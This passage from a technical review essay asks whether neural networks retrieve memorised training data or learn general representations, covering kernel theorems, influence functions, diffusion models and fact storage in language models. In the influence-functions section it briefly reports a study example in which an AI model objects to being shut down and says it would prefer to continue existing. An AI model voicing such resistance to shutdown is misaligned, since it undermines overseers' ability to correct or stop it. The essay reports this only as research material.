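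Mathematics is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It may have lost either memorised sums or precise machinery for calculation that few other tasks use, and Merullo and colleagues say their method can't distinguish the two. The edit removes weights that matter to few inputs, whether they hold a copied sentence or a specialised procedure. Among facts, accuracy fell most on the rarer ones. It fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies but barely changed on some common types of fact.

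Their image experiment is easier to interpret because they knew exactly what the network had to memorise. They repeated Zhang and colleagues' procedure on a small scale, training an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its images. It gave the false label for 82% of those images and the true one for 11%. After a similar edit, it gave the false label for only 4% and the true one for 67%, although it had never trained on their true labels. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67% to 72%. The network had already learned enough general features to recognise most of the mislabelled images, but the memorised labels had been overriding those features.

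### From storage to retrieval

The capacity estimate also limits fuzzy retrieval, which needs some record of each example it compares with the input. At 0.002 bits per token, a web page of 1,000 tokens gets about two bits of Llama 3 8B's storage on average, enough to sort it into one of four groups. The model therefore can't keep a useful separate record of most pages it trained on. It could retrieve from the small share of text that it stores in more detail, or from summaries of what many pages have in common. But a summary of thousands of pages is close to a general representation, and would largely count as generalisation under Morris and colleagues' measure.

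A model that recites a whole chapter from its opening words must have the chapter stored in its weights, so recitation shows that models store some long passages. For those passages, the model acts as a lookup table, with the prompt as the key. Neither the amount of text it stores nor the length of what it recites shows whether it also uses those passages to answer questions nobody has asked before.

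## Whether a network answers by comparing inputs with training examples

A network can depend on its training examples without keeping copies of them. Each example changed the weights a little during training, so the network's answer to a new question depends on the combined effect of all those changes. Domingos (2020) turned this observation into a theorem in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. The theorem is the strongest mathematical argument for the retrieval view, and it covers nearly anything that gradient descent can train, whereas Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is a claim about language models.

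### Kernel machines

A kernel machine stores training examples and answers a question by comparing it with each of them:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b.

Here x is the new input and x₁ to xₙ are the stored ones. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Training determines the constant b and the numbers aᵢ, which control how much each stored example counts.

Suppose the machine stores three sums: 1 + 2 = 3, 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 3 = 6. One common kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two questions plotted as points on a grid. It equals 1 for identical questions and falls quickly towards 0 as they move apart. To reproduce the three stored sums with b = 0, the machine needs aᵢ of about 1.85, 1.85 and 5.70. The question 2 + 2 has similarities of 0.607, 0.607 and 0.368 to the stored ones, so the answer is

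1.85 × 0.607 + 1.85 × 0.607 + 5.70 × 0.368 ≈ 4.3,

which is close to 4. But 36 + 59 is so far from all three that every similarity is practically 0, and the machine answers 0.

A different kernel multiplies the first numbers of the two questions together, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the products. With this kernel and b = 0, aᵢ of 1/9, 1/9 and 2/9 reproduce the stored sums. For 36 + 59 the similarities are 154, 131 and 285, and the answer is

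(154 + 131 + 2 × 285) / 9 = 95.

Both machines store the same three sums and answer by comparing new inputs with them, but they use different kernels to make the comparison. As a result, one behaves like fuzzy retrieval, while the other adds any two numbers correctly.

### Domingos's theorem

In Domingos's theorem, the kernel comes from the training process. The gradient of a network's output at x, written ∇y(x), lists how much the output would change for a small change in each weight. When gradient descent trains on an example xᵢ, it moves the weights in proportion to ∇y(xᵢ). This also changes the network's answer to x, roughly in proportion to the tangent kernel, ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ), which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two gradients.

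The tangent kernel explains why, in the two-weight neuron w₁a + w₂b that started with both weights at 0.5, one training step on 36 + 59 also raised the answer to 59 + 36 from 47.5 to 87.9. The neuron's gradient is the input pair (a, b), so the tangent kernel between the two questions is 59 × 36 + 36 × 59 = 4,248. The step added 0.0095 × (36, 59) to the weights, where 0.0095 is the step size times twice the error, so the answer rose by 0.0095 × 4,248 ≈ 40.4. We can read this as a kernel machine with one stored example, where the coefficient a₁ is 0.0095, the kernel value K is 4,248 and the constant b is 47.5, the answer before training.

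Domingos adds up these contributions over the whole of training. He defines the path kernel as

K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x)·∇y(xᵢ) dt,

where the integral follows the weights from their starting values to their final ones. He proves that as the step size shrinks towards zero, the trained network's output approaches

y = Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b.

The number aᵢ is an average, over training, of how sensitive the loss was to the network's output for example i, and b is the untrained network's output.

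Domingos says a kernel machine "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction". He concludes that a network's weights are effectively its training examples laid on top of one another. He thinks the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations, and that it helps explain why networks can become unreliable on inputs far from the nearest training example.

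### What the theorem leaves open

A technical objection is that Domingos's formula isn't quite that of a kernel machine. He acknowledges that his aᵢ and b depend on the question x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses the same values for every question. In the neuron above, b is 47.5 for 36 + 59 but 1.5 for 1 + 2. The theorem also assumes that training follows a smooth path, but real training takes steps of finite size. Bell, Geyer and colleagues found in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) that ordinary steps depart noticeably from that path.

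They fixed much of this for classifiers. Their version is exact for steps of finite size because it tracks how the gradient at the new input changes within each step. It requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input, which they ensure by setting the last layer's weights to zero. For other kinds of loss, they get a sum of separate kernel machines, one per training step. The technical objection therefore only slightly weakens the retrieval view.

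The theorem's generality is a bigger problem. If we start the neuron's weights at 0 and train it on the three sums above, both weights end up at 1 and the neuron adds any two numbers exactly. By Domingos's theorem it is a kernel machine, and its kernel is the one that gave 95 for 36 + 59. So being a kernel machine doesn't imply that a network does fuzzy retrieval or fails far from its training examples. Domingos points out that inputs can be far apart in the ordinary sense and close under the path kernel.

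The finished neuron also doesn't contain the three sums. Its weights are 1 and 1, and thousands of other sets of sums would have produced the same weights. Evaluating Domingos's formula requires the training data and a record of the weights at every step, but the neuron answers without either. The formula describes how training produced the answer, not how the network computes it. This difference is even more important in a large language model, which has far too little storage for a separate record of each training document.

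### Fixed and learned kernels

The path kernel depends on gradients, and in most networks the gradients change as the weights change. The network therefore learns its measure of similarity along with everything else. A small example is a network that outputs w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ for an input with two properties, x₁ and x₂. Its tangent kernel between inputs x and x′ is

4(w₁²x₁x₁′ + w₂²x₂x₂′).

If both weights start at 0.1, the two properties count equally, and the inputs (1, −1) and (1, 1) have a similarity of 0. Suppose we then train the network on varied inputs for which the right answer is always x₁. The weight w₁ grows to about 1 while w₂ stays near 0, and the similarity of the same two inputs rises to about 4. The network now treats them as alike because it has learned to use only the first property, which they share.

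Domingos argues that gradient descent does not discover a representation. The designers chose the function whose gradients make up the kernel, and gradient descent only selects features from the space that this function defines. But that space is enormous for a network with billions of weights, and selecting the features that matter for a task is most of what people mean by learning a representation.

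His conclusion fits better when the kernel stays fixed. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that this happens in the limit of infinitely wide networks, because each weight moves so little during training that the gradients hardly change. The kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, then depends on the network's design and not on the data. Such a network does answer by comparing new inputs with training examples, using a similarity measure that was set before training.

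Practical networks don't behave this way. In 2019 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues calculated the fixed kernel for an infinitely wide image classifier. It reached about 77% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, roughly six points lower than the corresponding ordinary network. In 2020 Stanislav Fort and colleagues measured the tangent kernels of ordinary image classifiers during training. The kernels changed rapidly in the first few passes through the data, and a kernel taken after these changes predicted much better than the initial one. Much of what a network learns seems to be in the kernel, the part that the theorem explains least.

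### Word statistics

A cruder kind of retrieval looks up what followed similar words in the training text. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested for this in transformers he had trained himself. Each of his rules takes up to seven preceding tokens and keeps each one, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those three words in the training text, while another counts what followed "the", any word, and then "dog". The rule's prediction is the share of matching passages that continued with each token.

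Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. For each next-token prediction on 100 unseen stories, he found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. This rule and the transformer gave the highest probability to the same token up to 79% of the time. For a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. In one story, the next word after "Roxy loved to" was "climb", but both the transformer and a rule for any word followed by "loved to" predicted "play".

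These figures overstate the support for the retrieval view, because Nguyen picked the best of several hundred rules after seeing what the transformer predicted. He calls the result descriptive, not explanatory, since it gives no way to tell in advance which rule will apply. When he used one fixed rule, which takes the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens found in the training text, agreement fell to 57% for TinyStories and 44% for Wikipedia.

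The close matches are only partly luck, though. Nguyen also compared the full sets of probabilities, using a distance that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. On TinyStories, the average distance from the transformer's predictions was 0.47 for the fixed rule and 0.27 for the best rule chosen with hindsight, so even the best rule assigned about a quarter of the probability differently from the transformer. Early in training, the transformer's predictions resembled those of rules that use only a few preceding words. Later they moved away from these and closer to rules that use more of the text.

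If transformers were essentially n-gram tables, we'd expect them to be good at learning one. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that they can represent any n-gram table, but learn tables of arbitrary probabilities less well than methods that count n-grams. Nguyen doubts that his rules would capture what the best language models do, such as writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request, but suggests that similar rules might apply to categories of words instead of individual words. Such rules would need something to assign words to categories, which again raises the question of whether the network learns representations.

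### Tracing answers to documents

Influence functions offer a more flexible test. They estimate how adding a document to the training data, or removing it, would change a particular output, without retraining the model. For a document z and some measure f of the output, such as the log-probability of an answer, the estimated influence is

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the document. The matrix H describes how sharply the average training loss rises as the weights move in each direction, so its inverse reduces the effect of changes that the rest of the data would resist. Without H⁻¹, the formula compares two gradients, much as the tangent kernel does, but only at the final weights. H is too large to compute for a language model, so researchers have to approximate it.

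In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that influence was usually spread over many documents, so typical outputs don't seem to come from a few memorised passages.

The kind of training passage that most influenced a reply also changed with the size of the model. In one example, an AI assistant objects to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words with this reply but were otherwise barely related to it, such as a news report about a governing coalition with "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, they included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its departing crew, and a story about a man dying of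 thirst in a desert. The larger model's effective measure of similarity seems to depend less on shared words and more on shared themes.

One surprising exception was that documents had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", for instance, we'd expect little influence from a document that only says "Warsaw is the capital of Poland". A network that stored the relation between the two names independently of wording shouldn't be this sensitive to order.

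Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how language models recall facts with how they solve simple mathematical problems. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. The researchers then ranked 5 million documents from the training data by their influence on each answer.

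If the models retrieve solutions, the documents containing them should rank among the most influential. If they apply a general method, documents that explain or use the method should have a similar influence on every question that needs it. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

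Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Many of these documents gave the formula for a slope or computer code that calculates it. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show this overlap, though Ruis and colleagues say that some of the overlap came from the way documents set out their steps.

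Ruis and colleagues searched only a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, and the documents with those answers ranked low. But a sum like 7 − 4 = 3 probably appears in thousands of documents, so removing any one would make little difference even if the model had memorised the sum. The slope results are better evidence, because the high-ranking documents there contained the method.

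### Can we trust influence functions?

All of this depends on whether the estimates are accurate, which researchers dispute. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, reported in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* One reason they give is that a model's weights can change without its behaviour changing. Grosse and colleagues had already warned that influence functions probably miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit. That is a serious gap, because a general procedure may well form that way.

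Influence functions are also bad at finding documents that state a fact. *DATE-LM* (2025) compares them with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query. In a test with a model of about a billion weights, BM25 placed 78% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while the approximation that Grosse, Ruis and their colleagues used placed 13%. If a solution is missing from the top 500, that is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it. The gap between factual and mathematical questions is more convincing, since Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both.

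But a document that states a fact may not be what taught the model that fact. The direct way to test this is to remove documents and retrain the model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical patterns with small transformers trained on Wikipedia. One pattern makes "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" correct and the same sentence with "herself" incorrect. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training text.

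Models retrained without the influential sentences did worse on all 15 patterns than models retrained without the same number of similar but randomly chosen sentences, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences that shared many words with the test questions lowered accuracy less. For the five patterns with enough examples to test, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern itself also lowered accuracy less, though many other examples remained in the training text. The influential sentences often shared part of the pattern's grammatical structure. Removing those for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so they weren't just good training material in general.

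This is hard to explain as retrieval based on shared words, because the models seem to have learned each pattern partly from sentences that don't contain it. However, the largest drops were mostly on patterns that the original models hadn't learned well, and these models had only about 67 million weights.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one with and one without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew which sentences the first model must have learned it from. They then checked whether influence functions identified those sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the pattern or fact. Lists of influential documents therefore seem useful for comparing kinds of question, but we shouldn't treat the top documents as the sources of an answer.

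### Image generators

With image generators, researchers can write down exactly what a network that only retrieved would do. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Suppose x is a noisy picture and σ is the amount of noise. For a finite set of training pictures xᵢ, the estimate of the clean picture that minimises the training loss is the weighted average

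D(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ²/2σ²),

where dᵢ is the distance between x and xᵢ. This is fuzzy retrieval with a fixed measure of similarity. For example, suppose there are two training pictures, at squared distances of 4 and 5 from x. When σ is 2, their weights are about 53% and 47%, so the result is a blend. When σ has fallen to 0.2, the nearer picture has more than 99.99% of the weight. The process therefore ends with a copy of a training picture.

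So a diffusion model that minimised its loss perfectly would only reproduce its training data. A model can make new pictures only if it does not reach that minimum.

In 2023 Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of diffusion models on sets of face photographs with no photograph in common, then gave both models in each pair the same starting noise. When the sets were small, each model reproduced faces from its own set. When each set had 100,000 photographs, the two models produced nearly the same face, and it wasn't a copy of any photograph in either set.

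The result rules out retrieval of whole pictures, because two models can't both have retrieved a photograph that neither has seen. It is weaker evidence against retrieval of smaller pieces, because two large sets of similarly framed faces probably contain many nearly identical eyes and patches of skin. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also found that the networks removed noise by breaking each picture down into wave-like patterns that followed its outlines and smooth areas, then suppressing the patterns that were mostly noise. The networks used similar patterns even on artificial data for which a different method would have been better, so their use of these patterns seems to come partly from their design.

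Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli argued in 2024 that simple diffusion models combine pieces of training pictures. They studied convolutional networks, which process a small window of the picture at a time and treat every position alike. Such a network can't compute the weighted average above because it never compares whole pictures. Kamb and Ganguli worked out that the best method within these limits is to compare each patch with patches from anywhere in any training picture. This produces mosaics of training patches that fit together locally.

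Their formula needs the training pictures and the size of the window, but no trained weights. On several sets of small pictures, it predicted the individual outputs of trained convolutional networks with a median r² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. It also explained some familiar mistakes, such as clothes with too many sleeves, since a patch doesn't show how many sleeves there are elsewhere.

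"Retrieves and recombines training data" describes these networks almost literally, even though the pictures are new. The account fits less well when a network has attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect one another; for one such network, the median r² was about 0.77. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention helps turn a mosaic into a coherent object, and the most widely used image generators rely on it heavily.

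Training time also affects whether a diffusion model copies its training pictures. In 2025 Tony Bonnaire and colleagues measured when models began to make good new pictures and when they began to copy. Models began to make good pictures after about the same amount of training whatever the size of the training set, but the training time before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the set's size. The researchers found the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of a simplified network. With a large enough training set, developers can stop training after a model has learned to make good pictures and long before it starts copying.

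Pictures that occur many times in the training data are an exception. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using the captions of 350,000 of its most duplicated training pictures. They found about a hundred near-copies of training pictures.

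## How language models store and retrieve facts

No rule leads from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport, or from Marie Curie's name to her profession, so a model has to store something about each person. If language models do anything that can be called "lookup", it should be recalling facts like these.

A plain lookup table has two properties that researchers can test for. It works in one direction, so a table indexed by name gives no quick way to find a name from a description. Its entries are also independent, so storing that A goes with B and B goes with C doesn't by itself connect A with C.

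### Why pure memorisation leaves little to find

In 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. The researchers call a task pure memorisation if earlier examples don't help with a new one, except by showing which answers are common. For instance, knowing one basketball player's team doesn't help predict another's.

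The posts distinguish microfeatures, which pick out one example or a small cluster of examples ("is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("first name is George"). Suppose researchers examine an activation halfway through a network that has memorised such facts. If the activation tracks a macrofeature of the names, it can't help produce the answer, because then the task would have allowed some generalisation. If it does help, it must be an arbitrary mixture of microfeatures, such as 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and so on. The network has no intermediate result for researchers to find, unlike a network that adds by carrying, which needs some internal state for the carry.

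We can write any function with finitely many inputs, including any neuron, as a table that lists the output for each input. But for a neuron that detects vertical edges in an image classifier, the description "responds to a vertical edge on the left" is far shorter than the table and also covers new pictures. Calling a neuron a lookup table is therefore informative only if the neuron has no shorter description.

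The argument applies only to the steps by which a network finds a fact. The result of a lookup can still be a representation. For example, once the model has retrieved the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, later layers can use "plays basketball" in the same way for him as for the many other people who share that property.

Many real tasks fall between memorisation and generalisation. To form English plurals, a model can add "s" to most nouns but has to memorise "children". The team calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb" and expects researchers to find structure only in the part the rules cover.

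### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Nikankin and colleagues' description of neurons as keys and values goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The layer adds up its neurons' values, each weighted by the neuron's activation. For an input x, the activation of neuron i is roughly

aᵢ = max(0, x·kᵢ + bᵢ),

where kᵢ is the neuron's key and bᵢ is a constant that sets how strong a match it needs.

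For example, a neuron can work like the table entry that links "Michael Jordan" to "basketball". Let x have four components, for "Michael", "Tim", "Jordan" and "Duncan", so that "Michael Jordan" is (1, 0, 1, 0). A neuron with the key (1, 0, 1, 0) and a constant of −1 has an activation of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for this name, and its value can add 1 to the score of "basketball". For "Michael Duncan", which is (1, 0, 0, 1), the activation is 1 − 1 = 0, so the neuron adds nothing.

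Geva and colleagues studied what keys respond to in a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. They picked 160 neurons at random and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the text for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers, they more often concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

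The values fit the lookup-table picture less well. In the upper layers, at most 3.5% of neurons had values that most strongly promoted the actual next word of the text that activated them most, though this is thousands of times better than chance. In the lower ten layers, there was almost no agreement.

A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer combined its neurons' outputs into a top prediction that was not the top prediction of any single neuron, which is closer to a bag of heuristics than to a lookup table. When the layer's prediction did match a single neuron's, the text was often short or the predicted word was one such as "the", so Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store a few very common patterns.

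*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats retrieval as only one interpretation of these layers. According to its title, the neurons are almost as easy to interpret as the features that sparse autoencoders recover. But a neuron may be interpretable whether it belongs to a lookup table or a general procedure.

### Hash and lookup

Google DeepMind's team studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For names of two tokens, they narrowed the search for where this recall happens to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. The input to these layers was the sum of the vectors for the first name and surname, and their output identified the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

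A model that stores facts about more people than it has neurons can't give each person a separate neuron, so some neurons must respond to several people. This causes a problem if the input is the sum of a first-name vector and a last-name vector. Suppose one neuron should respond to the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. With the key (1, 1, 1, 1) and a constant of −1, its activation is 1 for both players, but also for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. No other key solves this, because the two real names contain the same four parts as the two swapped names, and the scores x·k therefore add up to the same total for each pair. If both real names score above the threshold, at least one of the swapped names must too.

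The team's first hypothesis was that many neurons make such errors, but each covers a different set of athletes. Michael Duncan would then activate a few basketball neurons by mistake, while Michael Jordan would activate many. The hypothesis implies that each neuron reads the name directly and contributes to every fact about the person, but experiments contradicted both implications. Cutting the connections between the five layers damaged performance, so later layers depended on earlier ones. The team also disabled neurons one at a time and found that nine facts about Michael Jordan mostly depended on different neurons.

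The second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", is based on hash functions in computing, which turn each input into a code that looks random, so that similar inputs get unrelated codes. Under this hypothesis, early layers give every name its own code and later layers look the code up. Suppose Michael Jordan becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), Tim Duncan becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and the swapped names become (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). A neuron with the key (1, 1, 0, 0) then responds only to the two players.

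The strong form of the hypothesis, that the early layers only scramble names and contain no knowledge of who plays what, is false. The team tested it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a network's activations. If the early layers only scrambled names, the probe should have done no better than guessing until the lookup began. Instead, its accuracy started at about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones.

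The results better fit a weaker form, in which the early layers mostly hash but also hold some information about the sport. If a layer preserved the sum of the names, the average of its outputs for the two real names would equal the average for the two swapped names. In most of the layers, these averages differed 60–70% as much as those of unrelated names. In the same layers with their weights shuffled, they differed only 20–40% as much, so training seems to have increased the scrambling.

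The team also found one neuron that seemed to be part of the lookup. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Fixing it at its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, including the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

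The researchers say the weaker form is very hard to falsify, and they never worked out how the 50,000 neurons jointly produce the answers. This failure would be expected if their argument about memorisation is right, but also if the layers have a structure nobody has thought to look for.

### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested in *The Reversal Curse* whether language models store facts in a form they can retrieve in either direction. They trained existing models further on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they prompted a model with the description, the right name was no more likely to follow than random words, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

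"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the problem lies in how they store facts during training, not in their ability to reverse them. The asymmetry also fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that documents had little influence on an answer if they mentioned the answer before the subject.

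The training objective at least partly explains why a language model can fail to recall a fact in reverse order. A model that only predicts the next token learns what follows "Daphne Barrington" in a sentence, but reading that sentence doesn't train it to produce her name after the film's title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks and can use the text on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%.

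Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. As a remedy, they train on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. As of 2026, researchers still treat the reversal curse as a failure of next-token training. A current chatbot may well answer questions about a famous person in both directions, but it could have learned each direction separately.

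The reversal curse is good evidence that models don't store a fact as a relation they can use in either direction. It is weaker evidence against representations in general, because a model could have a detailed representation of Daphne Barrington, including her job and her films, and still be able to retrieve it only from her name.

### Questions that need two facts

Facts learned through fine-tuning are also hard to combine. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights on medical and academic facts that were new to the models. Two of the facts were that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked which drug targets the genes that the embryo expresses. The models recalled 97–100% of the single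 facts but correctly answered only 5–18% of such two-step questions.

The models did much better, at 77–98%, when asked which gene or protein two drugs had in common. That task is easier because the model has often already memorised the answer for each drug separately.

Dai, Rao and colleagues suspected that the models had stored the facts in layers where the mechanism for combining them couldn't use them. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so the middle layers can't use anything that becomes available only in a late one. The researchers tested this explanation by copying the activations for the first item in the question, such as "embryo", from one layer into another in the same model. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on two-step questions rose to 18–54%.

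The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, which should produce some improvement by itself. As a control, they copied activations from an unrelated fact. For the Qwen models on medical questions, this gave 15–19%, compared with 44–54% for the right activations. Asking these models to write out their steps gave 13–39%. The right activations evidently contained something useful that the models weren't using.

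The researchers then built the correction into training by pulling the activations in a middle layer towards those in a later one. Accuracy on two-step questions nearly doubled for two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth for two Llama models, though from a low base. Recall of single facts didn't get worse.

A model that recalls nearly every fact but can't combine two of them behaves much like a table. But moving stored activations from one part of the network to another often helped the model combine facts, while moving an entry within an ordinary table wouldn't help anyone combine entries. The activations therefore seem to be in a form that the rest of the network can use.

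Models often fail questions that combine two facts learned in the original training, such as "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?", even when they can state each fact separately. They sometimes succeed, though. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

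Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The model could have stored "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair instead, since many texts mention both. To check that it used the Texas features, they replaced them with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". When they inserted features for Georgia, it answered "Atlanta".

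Changing the features for the state led the model to produce the right capital of another state. This should not have happened if the model had simply retrieved "Austin" as the word stored with "Dallas", so the experiment shows an intermediate step. Since no rule leads from Texas to Austin, the model still seems to have relied on retrieval, making two lookups connected by a representation of the state. A weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin worked alongside this two-step route.

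This was a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The example is compatible with the fine-tuning failures. Web text mentions Texas in many contexts, which gives a model many chances to learn a representation of it that later steps can use, but the fine-tuned models saw each new fact phrased in only a few ways.

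### Facts arranged as a map

Networks can also combine stored facts without a chain of lookups. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025) trained networks to memorise which points in a large diagram are neighbours. The diagram resembles a railway map with many lines of equal length running out from one central station.

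They compare two ways to store such pairs. In associative memory, every station u has an arbitrary code φ(u), and a separate matrix W records which stations are neighbours:

score(u, v) = φ(u)ᵀ W φ(v).

The score is high for neighbours and low for all other pairs, so this is a lookup table. In geometric memory, there is no separate table, and the codes themselves hold the information:

score(u, v) = φ(u)·φ(v).

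For example, suppose three successive stations have the codes A = (2, 0), B = (2, 1) and C = (1, 2). The neighbours A and B score 4, as do B and C. A and C score 2, although the training data never pair them. A station on another line, with the code (−2, 0), scores −4 with A. The codes therefore show that A and C are close together, whereas a lookup table of neighbours would give them the same low score as any other unconnected pair.

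In the main test, the network received the last station on a line and had to name the first station after the centre. It trained on all the neighbouring pairs and on the answers for 75% of the lines, and was tested on the rest. A network that stored the map as a lookup table would have to work back through as many as ten stations before producing its first token. Training gives no partial reward for getting some of the steps right, so this should be very hard to learn by gradient descent. Yet transformers did far better than chance, and in some cases answered perfectly, on maps with up to 50,000 stations.

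The network could do this because stations on the same line had similar codes. It only had to find the first station whose code best matched that of the last. When the researchers froze the codes at arbitrary values, leaving only associative memory, networks failed at the task.

Similar codes formed even when the network trained only on neighbouring pairs, so the need to answer questions about a whole line doesn't explain the map. Lack of room for a table doesn't explain it on small maps either, because the same networks could store the pairs as a table if the codes were frozen. The table also formed faster, after about two training steps compared with about 100 for the geometric codes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the effect to a bias in how gradient descent trains a simple two-layer network, but they don't have a full explanation for transformers.

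This is strong evidence that a network can memorise separate facts without storing them as a table of separate entries. However, it comes from artificial data and fairly small networks, and the largest maps required training on each pair in both directions to avoid the reversal curse. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also say that the associative view is enough for unrelated facts. Facts about which sport each athlete plays are close to that case, unlike those linking cities, states and capitals. How table-like a network's memory is may depend on how closely the facts are connected.

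### Adding a real lookup table

The Chinese company DeepSeek has tried giving a transformer an actual lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary transformers cannot look something up directly and have to "simulate retrieval through computation". In Geva and colleagues' model, for example, each feed-forward layer compares its input with all 4,096 keys. DeepSeek's module, Engram, calculates where an entry is and reads it directly.

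Engram is a form of hash and lookup by design. At each position in the text, it works as follows:

1. It takes the last two tokens, and separately the last three, after merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple".
2. Several hash functions turn each sequence into row numbers in large tables. The tables can't have a row for every sequence, since even pairs of tokens number nearly 10 billion, so some sequences share a row. Using several hash functions makes it unlikely that two sequences share all their rows.
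3. It fetches the rows, which are lists of numbers learned in training, and joins them into one list, e.
4. It compares e with the current activations h and decides how much of it to use.

The last step calculates a gate between 0 and 1. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the gate is

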